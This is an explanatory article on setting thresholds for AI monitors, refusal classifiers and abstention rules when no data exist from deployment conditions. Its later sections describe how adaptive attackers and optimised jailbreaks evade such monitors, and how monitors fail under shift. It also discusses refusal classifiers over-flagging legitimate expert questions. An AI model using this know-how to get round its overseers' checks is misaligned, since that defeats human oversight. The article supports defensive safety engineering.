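# Tuning safety mechanisms without data from the conditions they must handle

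## What is tuned and which data can be missing

A safety mechanism is a component that can block, reroute, flag or withhold an output of an AI system. For example, a monitor checks requests or answers and flags suspicious ones, a refusal classifier stops harmful answers, and an abstention rule withholds an answer that the system has no good basis for giving. All of these mechanisms compute a numerical score for each case and act when the score passes a threshold. Tuning is the work of choosing the threshold and the model that produces the scores.

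Tuning requires examples, ideally from the target conditions, meaning the users, inputs, attacks and base rates that the mechanism will face in use. Often the developer has none, because the product has not launched or nobody has invented the attack yet. The developer does have source data, which are the labelled examples available during development. There are limits to what anyone can prove about the target conditions from source data, and thresholds that looked fine before launch have failed after it.

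### From score to decision

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, describes a free monitor that takes a text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. A frame from a war film, for example, is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. In the forum thread *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer describes a customer who wrote to a chat assistant, in Portuguese, that the time clock had failed to register some employees. The monitor flagged the message for violence with a score of 0.356, most likely because Portuguese uses the same verb for clocking in and for beating someone. The developer fixed this by blocking only messages that score above 0.5. This is the simplest form of threshold tuning, but nobody can tell from one harmless message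 how many harmful ones the new threshold lets through.

If a chemistry student asks Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, about a dangerous reaction, a refusal classifier may block the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that scores the exchange while Claude is writing and stops the answer if the score gets too high. A developer can also choose a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

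Abstention matters for an app that names skin lesions from photographs, because someone will eventually upload a condition that was absent from the training images, or skin with no lesion. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, study scores that measure how unfamiliar an image is. They suggest using such a score to decide whether to discard the app's prediction, and call the threshold for that decision "a safety-critical design choice".

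Each mechanism acts on a case x when f(x) ≥ θ, where f is the score and θ is the threshold. Some developers reverse the scale so that low scores mean danger, but the two conventions are equivalent.

### Measuring mistakes

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the mechanism flags. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a developer who raises it to reduce needless refusals may also miss more harmful cases.

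The false alarm rate depends on what counts as one case. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor fires at any step, so a longer task has more chances to trigger one. In a hypothetical example, if each step of a harmless 50-step task had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 40% of harmless tasks would set off the alarm.

Many developers choose a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept, and set the threshold so that the FPR on some set of harmless examples just meets it. The examples used to set the threshold are the calibration set. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set the thresholds of several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of it. On Anthropic's own traffic, three systems tuned this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. All three stayed within the budget,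 but WildChat only roughly predicted their refusal rates. Lower thresholds would have used more of the budget and caught more attacks.

*ConfGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to an abstaining monitor for AI agents that look after industrial machines. With a budget of 5% and calibration machines from the same simulated population as the machines in use, the monitor wrongly escalated 2.1% to 3.4% of time windows on average. This result depends on the calibration machines coming from the operating regimes that the monitor will see.

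Researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors before choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the score is useless. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not help researchers choose one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues constructed hypothetical detectors with identical AUROC, some with a wide gap between the two groups of scores and some with hardly any. Almost any sensible threshold works when the gap is wide, but a small error in the threshold ruins the detector when there is hardly any gap.

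### Why a small false-positive rate can still swamp the true alarms

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company grades its moderation of Facebook and Instagram, puts it in everyday terms: of everything Meta removed for breaking its rules, how much really broke them. Precision follows from the other quantities. With π for the base rate,

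precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

In a hypothetical example, a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful messages and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer reads about 111 false alarms for every harmful message.

Suppose the developer measured the 1% FPR on unrepresentative data and the real FPR is 5%. The monitor then raises 49,995 false flags, and precision falls to about 0.2%. It catches the same harmful messages as before, but the review team has about five times as much to read. For half the flags to be right, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000.

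| Invented example: 1,000,000 messages, 100 harmful | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 90%, FPR 1% | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| TPR 90%, FPR 5% | 90 | 49,995 | about 0.2% |

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concluded that researchers in the field still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate must be to count as low. Axelsson's example was a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% FPR, the same proportions as above. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats the example. Its detector for malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, and they only later traced the excess to the base rate.

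Standard test sets hide the problem because they contain far too many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. In the test sets that also included harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. The researchers calculated that if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, one of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. They write that real attack shares are likely to be small and unknown. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall (another name for TPR) for rare threats, but warns that precision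 is misleading when the test set inflates the share of attacks. It also recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate.

Counts matter as well as rates. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) estimates how many harmless items the company removed, and notes that the number grows with enforcement even when precision stays constant. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of hundreds of billions of posts and other items. Since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, a rate below that limit could still affect a great many people. Meta can estimate these figures by sampling its traffic, but a developer has no traffic to sample before launch and has to guess.

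### The separate choices that need data

The threshold is the last of several choices that each require examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of these choices. The team, at Google DeepMind, built monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the AI model they monitor.

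- They compared many probe designs. With a typical training run for each, the best design had a weighted test error of 0.025, against 0.064 for the plainest one.
- They chose which layer of the model to read, and took one from the middle. The choice can matter a good deal: Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on all layers let about 1.4% of a stored set of attacks through, and that probes on fewer layers did worse.
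- For monitors that consist of a language model with written instructions, they had to choose the prompt. They tried eight alternatives, saw no significant improvement, and kept the original.
- They decided when to stop training. They settled on 1,000 passes over the data, having seen little or no overfitting on the validation sets, the examples they had set aside for such decisions.
- They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This cut test error by 0.008 on average, far less than a good choice of design did.
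- They set the threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors on the validation sets. False positives on ordinary traffic carried a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2.

The validation sets held two types of data, short harmless prompts and short attacks, while the final test covered nine. Four of the nine, including very long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), appeared in neither training nor validation. Kramár and colleagues deliberately kept the validation and test data different so that the test would measure performance under unfamiliar conditions. They also noticed that, of the 100 starting points, the one that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they had picked. They suspect that a better mix of validation data would narrow the gap.

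These choices can also become outdated. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its monitor, so a 50% cut-off may not mean the same thing next year. It tells developers that rules built on the monitor's scores may need recalibration.

### What may be missing, and why

Data can be missing simply because the product has not launched and has no traffic. The relevant data can also be rare. In the invented example above, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random messages will find one harmful message on average. Privacy rules can keep staff from reading real conversations even when a company stores millions of them. Some data does not exist yet because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, attackers typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Cost can also be an obstacle. Google DeepMind's team could generate very long prompts, but training on them cost 22 times as much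 as training on short ones.

| What is missing | Usual reasons | What the developer can still measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful target cases | Harm is rare; attackers have not yet invented the attacks | FPR, from harmless target cases | TPR and precision |
| Harmless target cases | No launch yet; privacy rules | TPR, on attacks that testers have collected | FPR and the number of false flags |
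| Labels for target cases | Too much traffic to read; privacy rules; expert reviewers are expensive | The share of traffic that the mechanism flags | Which flags are right, and how much harm goes unflagged |
| All target data | No launch yet; a new product or a new group of users | Performance on substitute data only | FPR, TPR, precision and the base rate |

Harmful cases are the most dangerous data to lack, because a low false positive rate can be mistaken for evidence of safety. Controlling false positives on safe data does not limit the share of harmful cases that are missed, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes about its own calibration procedure.

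When harmless cases are missing from the tuning data, a developer can underestimate the false positive rate (FPR). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's refusal classifiers had an FPR of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, an expert-level benchmark. A developer who had only the MMLU questions would not have known that the classifiers would wrongly flag professional chemists' questions much more often.

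When harm is very rare, unlabelled traffic can be used to estimate the FPR. Nearly every flag is false, so the share of traffic that the mechanism flags is close to the FPR. In the invented example, the monitor flags 1.009% of messages and the true FPR is 1%. There is no comparable way to estimate the TPR from unlabelled traffic.

A developer with no data from the target conditions needs a stand-in set, which is data from elsewhere used for tuning instead. WildChat, for example, served as a stand-in for Anthropic's traffic.

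### Three ways the target conditions can differ

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. Kramár and colleagues tested this by putting harmful requests into very long prompts full of computer code. A request for help with an attack is as harmful inside a million words as it is alone, so its label stays the same. The simplest probe missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. A more sophisticated probe, which averages over the prompt with learned weights, missed 10.0% of the short attacks and 87.9% of the long ones. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000. It weights each source example by how much more common that input is in the target conditions than in the source data. This requires source examples that resemble the target inputs, and here the training data contained no long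 prompts.

Label shift is a change in the share of cases that are harmful, while harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector that doctors start using in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, an outbreak makes many more patients ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray. A fixed detector's output depends on the illness only through the image, so its TPR and FPR stay the same, but its precision rises. If the hypothetical service above received 1,000 harmful messages per million instead of 100, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of about 8% rather than 0.9%.

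The third possibility is a change in what counts as harmful, which statisticians call concept shift. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five safety policies to the same 62 pairs of images. A photograph of a couple embracing is harmless by ordinary standards but violates the strictest policy, which forbids any physical intimacy. A label based on ordinary standards is therefore wrong under that policy, and importance weights cannot correct it. Giving the mechanism the new rules in writing may not be enough either. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image filters often recognise risky content but do not reliably follow a changed policy.

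*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the data alone. Suppose a monitor's flags double in a week. Attacks may have become more common, in which case precision has risen and there is a case for lowering the threshold. Or a university may have signed up its computer-security students, who ask harmless questions that resemble attacks, in which case precision has fallen and the threshold may need to go up. Until someone labels some of the flagged messages, the developer has to choose between these explanations using outside knowledge of who the users are.

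## What can be guaranteed without target data

Without labels from the target conditions, no procedure can guarantee a good monitor in every case, because two sets of target conditions can look identical to the developer yet require opposite decisions. Guarantees become possible once the developer assumes something about how the target conditions relate to the source data. Unlabelled traffic can sometimes refute such an assumption but never fully confirm it.

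### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the developer of a monitor for a messaging service has labelled messages from last year and many unlabelled messages from this year. A tenth of this year's messages contain a slang term that never appears in last year's. In world A, the term is a code word for stolen credit cards, and every message that contains it is harmful. In world B, it is an item in a popular game, and every message that contains it is harmless.

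1. The labelled data are the same in both worlds, because the term is absent from them.
2. The unlabelled messages are also the same, word for word.
3. Any tuning procedure therefore produces the same monitor in both worlds.
4. Suppose this monitor flags a share p of the messages that contain the term. In world A it misses the other 1 − p, and in world B it wrongly flags p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

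Ten times as many unlabelled messages would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. Flagging at random would not help either, because it only sets p to some value between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the game could answer the question in a minute, but only by using outside knowledge.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a formal version of this argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. For any procedure, and any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, they construct target conditions under which the procedure has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half the cases wrong.

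A cautious developer could flag every message that contains the term. This catches all of the new harm in world A, but needlessly blocks a tenth of the traffic in world B. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved that a similar tradeoff is unavoidable for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, where the safest answer is always to return every label. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a rule that is reliable in both worlds must return larger sets than necessary in one of them.

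### A bound with one unknown term

Researchers can still say what the error under the target conditions depends on. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a class of models, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features, and show that every model in the class satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ.

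- The source error is the share of source cases that the model gets wrong. The developer can measure it.
- The distance compares the inputs, without their labels. Take two models from the class and count how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Half the distance is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair of models can produce. The developer can estimate it from unlabelled data, in principle by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
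- λ is the error of the best joint model, the one model in the class with the lowest sum of source error and target error. Nobody can compute this sum without target labels.

The proof compares the developer's model with the best joint model. When the developer's model is wrong on a target input, either the joint model is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target inputs exceeds their rate on source inputs by at most half the distance. On source inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of the developer's model is therefore at most the sum of its source error, half the distance, and λ, which is the joint model's source error plus its target error.

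In the slang example, if the models in the class can react to the new term, two of them may agree on all of last year's messages and disagree on the tenth of this year's that contain the term, so half the distance is at least 10%. If the models cannot react to the term, the distance may be small, but λ may be large because a model that ignores the term may have no way to get those messages right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of this trade-off in a popular technique that trains a model to ignore whatever distinguishes source from target. The technique can shrink the distance while raising λ, and the developer sees only that the distance has shrunk.

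The bound is also too loose for rare harms. With finite samples, it has a further term, 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each side, d measures the flexibility of the model class, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For d = 10, a million examples from each side and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 0.07. In the invented service described earlier, where 100 messages in a million are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has an error of 0.01%, so a guarantee of at most 7% error would not rule out a monitor that misses every harmful message.

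### Assumptions that are weaker than they sound

Covariate shift guarantees little by itself, as an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows. They place the source cases at odd-numbered points along a line, all with the label 0, and the target cases at the even-numbered points between them, all with the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so none changes its label. The two sets of inputs are also very close together. Yet the best simple cut-off for the source data is wrong on nearly every target case. Similarly, two long messages are rarely identical, so assuming that identical messages keep their labels is of little use unless similar messages usually have similar labels too.

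A small distance and a small λ are both provably necessary for successful learning, and together they are sufficient. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough. Importance weighting does not remove the problem, because two tasks can have the same unlabelled target inputs and yet weighting makes the model succeed on one and fail on the other.

Abstention rules face a related difficulty when they must recognise kinds of input that were absent from training, as in the skin-lesion app. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may follow any distributions, no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as its training data grow. Where the two kinds overlap, the best decision depends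 on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which an algorithm cannot estimate from training data that contain none. The guarantee can still be impossible when the two kinds never overlap. Their longer study, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold, so the difficulty is not only in choosing one. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

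These results concern the worst case, but detectors often do well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, offer a possible explanation. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough for a guarantee, but show that a minimum gap between them is. If the two kinds always lie more than some known distance apart, anything within that distance of a familiar example must be familiar. A detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar inputs as its examples cover more of the familiar region. Such a gap may well exist between X-rays and photographs of cats, but there is none between ordinary requests and harmful requests worded like them.

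### What each assumption permits

Even measuring an existing monitor's accuracy requires an assumption when there is no labelled target data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the accuracy of an arbitrary model on target data can be calculated from source data and unlabelled target inputs only if further assumptions determine the labels of those inputs.

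The estimated share of harmful messages can depend heavily on whether the developer assumes label shift or covariate shift. In an invented example, a monitor flags 1,200 of 10,000 source messages, including 840 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 360 of the 9,000 harmless ones. In the target traffic it flags 2,400 of 10,000, and the developer knows nothing else about the messages. Under label shift, the TPR and FPR stay at 84% and 4%, so 25% of the target messages must be harmful to produce that many flags. Under covariate shift, 70% of flagged messages and about 1.8% of unflagged ones are harmful, as in the source data, so about 18% of the target messages are harmful.

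| Invented example: 2,400 flags in 10,000 target messages | True flags | False flags | Missed harmful messages | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If label shift holds | 2,100 | 300 | 400 | 4% |
| If covariate shift holds | 1,680 | 720 | about 138 | about 8.8% |

Two other assumptions are common. Exchangeability means the calibration and target cases are statistically interchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together and split at random. A bounded distance means the target conditions may differ from the source data in any way, up to a stated limit. For example, if every kind of harmless message is at most three times as common in the target traffic as in the calibration data, the FPR can at most triple. Han and colleagues list methods with guarantees under each of these four assumptions, and stress that their negative result applies only when no such link between source and target exists.

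| Assumption | What it permits | What unlabelled target data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | The threshold keeps its average error rate on target cases; conformal calibration relies on this | A difference in the inputs refutes it; matching inputs do not prove that the labels match |
| Covariate shift | Estimates of target error by importance weighting, if the source data cover all the target inputs | Whether the source data cover the target inputs, but not whether the labels stayed the same |
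| Label shift | Estimates of the new share of harmful cases, and from it the precision | Inputs that no mix of the old harmful and harmless cases could produce refute it; a match does not prove it |
| Bounded distance | A threshold with enough margin for the worst case within the limit | An estimate of how far the inputs moved, but not how far the labels did |

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that nobody can verify assumptions such as covariate shift without target labels. Lipton and colleagues are more hopeful about label shift, and suggest reweighting the source data to the estimated new share of each class, then testing whether the result resembles the target inputs. This test can expose a bad assumption, but both rows of the invented example would pass it, because a mix with 25% harmful messages reproduces the 2,400 flags exactly, whichever row is true.

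Another option is a procedure that may refuse to produce a model. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare statistical summaries of the source and target inputs, such as the averages of features and of their products, and refuse if the summaries differ too much. If the procedure accepts, the target error is at most a constant multiple of λ plus a small margin. They proved this for fairly simple models, including linear classifiers and decision trees, when the source inputs follow certain standard distributions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks. Both guarantees include λ, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no procedure of this type can avoid it. An accepted model can therefore still be wrong if the meaning of the inputs has changed.

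### Why false alarms are easier to bound than misses

The FPR depends only on how harmless cases score, and the TPR depends only on how harmful cases score. A developer with enough harmless examples can therefore set a threshold and bound the FPR on similar traffic without knowing anything about the attacks. This doesn't guarantee any particular TPR. With a threshold that lets 99% of harmless messages through, the monitor may catch 95% of an attack that scores well above harmless messages, but it will catch only 1% of an attack that scores just as they do.

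Bounding the misses takes more information. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, worked out one way to do it, with the example of a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to unknown species. Their method needs a clean set of known species, an unlabelled field sample that contains some unknown ones, and an upper limit on the share α of unknown specimens in that sample. The scores in the field sample are a mixture, so the method can subtract the known part:

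F_unknown = (F_mixed − (1 − α) × F_known) / α,

where each F gives the share of cases that score at or below a given value. The method then picks a threshold that most of the unknown specimens exceed.

Dividing by α magnifies every sampling error, so the data requirement grows roughly with 1/α². By Liu and colleagues' formula, a guarantee to within five percentage points of the intended detection rate, at 95% confidence, needs about 315,000 examples in each set when α is 10%, and about 35 million when it is 1%. For the invented service with one harmful message in 10,000, it needs about 350 billion. Liu and colleagues found the formula fairly loose, but their experiments on synthetic data showed the same difficulty. With α at 1% and an intended detection rate of 98%, the method detected 71% of the unknown cases with 100 examples in each set, and 93% with 10,000. Overestimating α by at most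 one percentage point also raised the FPR by between 1 and 34 points on their benchmark data.

Target labels are far more efficient, if the developer can get them. Han and colleagues give a formula for the fewest labelled examples per class that can support a useful threshold. For a two-class monitor to have a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence, the formula requires 86 harmful examples from the target conditions. With fewer, their procedure treats every case as possibly harmful. But if one message in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads messages at random would have to read about 860,000 to find 86 harmful ones.

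### Attackers who adapt

These guarantees all assume that the harmful cases come from a fixed source. Liu and colleagues say that their type of guarantee "does not make sense" against an adversary, because it requires the unknown cases to follow a well-defined distribution. An adaptive attacker chooses each new attempt based on what the monitor has already blocked.

Such an attacker defeats each assumption in the table. New attacks are not interchangeable with old ones if the attacker selects them for getting past the monitor. Label shift fails because harmful cases no longer look as they did. A harmful request may keep its label under any wording, as covariate shift requires, but the attacker can choose wordings that the source data lack, so importance weighting has no relevant examples to reweight. Limiting the distance between the source data and the traffic as a whole doesn't help either.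 In the invented service, attackers could replace all 100 harmful messages and change only 0.01% of the traffic. The TPR could fall from 90% to zero while a test on the traffic hardly registered the change.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives one kind of guarantee that still holds, for a classifier that may abstain and that sees the unlabelled test inputs before it decides. If the correct labels follow some rule from a known and limited class, the classifier makes few errors even when an attacker who knows everything about it chooses the inputs. It is also guaranteed to abstain rarely on inputs like its training data, but this guarantee doesn't cover harmless users who write in unfamiliar ways. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that a classifier can learn with arbitrary test inputs only if it can both abstain and see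 those inputs in advance.

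## Building stand-in validation sets

Developers usually tune on stand-in validation sets rather than wait for a guarantee. Each set depends on a guess about what the missing cases are like.

| Stand-in set | What it replaces | It works if | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers from another source | Unfamiliar or harmful cases | Settings that suit one kind of outlier suit the others | Excellent results on the stand-in, much worse ones on a third dataset |
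| The model's own mistakes | Unfamiliar inputs | The model is about as unsure of new inputs as of those it gets wrong | Few mistakes to tune on; confident answers to strange inputs |
| A known class or attack family, left out of training | New classes or attacks | New kinds differ from known ones about as much as known ones differ from each other | The best threshold depends heavily on what the developer leaves out |
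| Cases written by a model | Any missing cases | The writer covers what users and attackers will write | A simple classifier can tell written cases from real ones |
| Public chat logs | Harmless traffic | The people in the logs resemble the product's users | The share of flagged traffic after launch is far from the budget |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | The hardest harmless traffic | Real users phrase such questions as the benchmark does | False flags fall on the benchmark but not on similar prompts from elsewhere |

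Researchers can test a stand-in by tuning on one dataset and treating another as the target conditions. They first did this with detectors of unfamiliar images.

### Outliers from another source

An image classifier gives each image a probability for every class it knows, and the highest of these tends to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, widened this gap with a detector called ODIN. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. It also nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability, which raises it more for familiar images. Anyone using ODIN has to choose the temperature, the size of the nudge and the threshold below which an image counts as unfamiliar.

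Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the nudge with 1,000 images from the same outlier set that supplied the test images. Their classifier knew CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. With a threshold that let 95% of CIFAR-10 images through, ODIN missed 4.3% of cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, while the plain probability missed 34.7%. (The paper calls this miss rate a false-positive rate, because it counts familiar images as the positive cases.)

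A developer without target data cannot tune like this, but an appendix describes a more relevant experiment. Liang and colleagues tuned on each of seven outlier sets and tested on all seven. On one of their two networks, six of the tuning sets, including two of pure noise, gave the same results, with a 7.5% miss rate on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures. Tuning on the seventh set, cropped pictures of scenes, gave a 14.9% miss rate on the same pictures. The best nudge was zero for the cropped scenes and 0.0014 for the other six sets.

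They concluded that the choice of tuning set appears to be "unimportant". That is reasonable compared with the 40.7% that the plain probability missed, but doubling the misses by picking the wrong stand-in is a serious problem for a safety mechanism. The developer could not have seen this problem in the tuning results, since the settings chosen on cropped scenes missed only 8.1% of other cropped scenes. The outliers in all seven sets were also fairly easy to detect. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 with different classes, ODIN missed 47.2%.

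In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) developed a standard test in which the outliers change between tuning and testing. Each trial used three datasets: familiar images, one set of outliers for tuning, and a different set for testing. Half of the test images were familiar, so guessing would score 50%. They ran each method on 308 combinations of datasets. One method was an ordinary classifier trained to separate the familiar images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same dataset as the tuning outliers, but its accuracy fell to 68% when they came from a third dataset. It had learned to tell two particular datasets apart, which is easier than recognising unfamiliar images.

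Accuracy was overestimated most for methods with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers. ODIN did best on larger, more realistic images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%. ODIN and the plain probability both detected outliers better with the network design that was worse at classifying images. Shafaei and colleagues advise developers to tune on the most varied outliers they can find, and to prefer a method whose accuracy drops little when the outliers change.

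Later researchers tried to do without tuning outliers. Generalised ODIN (2020) learns the temperature while the classifier trains on familiar images. In *OOD-SEG*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Generalised ODIN with ODIN on surgical images, where the task is to name the tissue at each pixel and reject pixels of unknown kinds. ODIN had the higher average AUROC on all three datasets. They ran ODIN with a temperature of 10 because a fairly low value suited this task, although every tuning set in Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments had favoured 1,000. So even when all the stand-in sets for one task favour the same setting, that is weak evidence that the setting will suit another task.

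### The model's own mistakes

The developer of a skin-lesion app may have no pictures of unknown conditions, but does have pictures of known lesions that the app got wrong. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, showed how to use such mistakes. They trained image classifiers to output a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. During training, a network could lower its confidence to get part of the correct answer as a hint, but was penalized for doing so. It therefore learned to output low confidence where it was likely to be wrong.

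To set a threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images, researchers divided held-out familiar images into those the network got right and those it got wrong, then chose the confidence that best separated the two groups. On three networks, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the error was 10.6% to 12.7%, compared with 9.1% to 10.9% for thresholds tuned on real outliers. When the confidence score was simply the network's top probability, tuning on mistakes instead of real outliers raised the error by at most 0.6 percentage points.

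DeVries and Taylor call the mistakes a "conservative proxy", because in all their tests the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one for real outliers. It rejected more unfamiliar images, but also more familiar ones, so an app using it would abstain more often than necessary.

This stand-in is easy to build, but it has fewer examples as the model improves. One of their networks had an error rate of 4.39% on CIFAR-10, which leaves about 439 mistakes among 10,000 test images. Large networks may make no mistakes on their training data, so the developer needs held-out examples. The mistakes also all come from familiar kinds of input. A monitor's low confidence on known attacks doesn't show whether it will be confidently wrong about a new one.

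### Leaving out a known class or attack family

A developer who knows several kinds of case can pretend not to know one of them. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, turned this into a procedure for image classifiers:

1. Remove one known class and train the model on the rest.
2. Score images from the remaining classes and from the removed one, and find the threshold that best separates them.
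3. Repeat this for every known class.
4. Average the thresholds, and use the result to detect classes that nobody has seen yet.

When a new class appears, the developer finds the threshold that would have been best for it and adds that threshold to the average.

Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez compared the leave-one-out threshold with one set with advance access to data from the new class. The two performed similarly overall, but not in some cases, such as handwritten digits when the model knew seven of the ten. There, the threshold set with advance access caught 66% of images of a new digit, the leave-one-out threshold caught 39%, and a fixed rule from earlier work caught 28%. The 39% is an average over ten runs with different known digits, with a standard deviation of 27 points, so success depended greatly on which digits were missing.

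The results also depended on how step 2 defined "best". The figures above come from maximising the geometric mean of two accuracies, on known digits and on new ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. When Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez maximised the ordinary average instead, the leave-one-out threshold caught only 22% of the new digit's examples.

Wang and colleagues left out patients as well as classes. They divided each dataset into four groups of patients or animals and four groups of tissues, and trained 16 models, each without the test patients and one group of tissues. This prevents a detector from scoring well just because it recognises a patient. They chose the threshold with the best average result over the 16 models. The final model still has to learn all the tissues, so its threshold comes from slightly different models.

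The same approach works for attacks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested eight detectors against ten families of jailbreak. Their results show that a detector's performance on nine families can be a poor guide to its performance on the tenth. With the language model Llama 2, the detector GradSafe had an average AUROC of about 0.88 on nine of the families but 0.25 on the other, which relies on persuasion, so it usually rated a harmless prompt as more suspicious than one of those attacks.

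Leaving out a family of attacks simulates a new kind of attack, but not an attacker who studies the monitor. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against each of four existing detectors, the detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks.

### Cases written by a model

If no suitable examples exist, the developer can have a model write some. The usual procedure is to describe each type of harmful and harmless case, generate many variants, and have people check a sample of the labels. (AI companies also train refusal classifiers on such data.)

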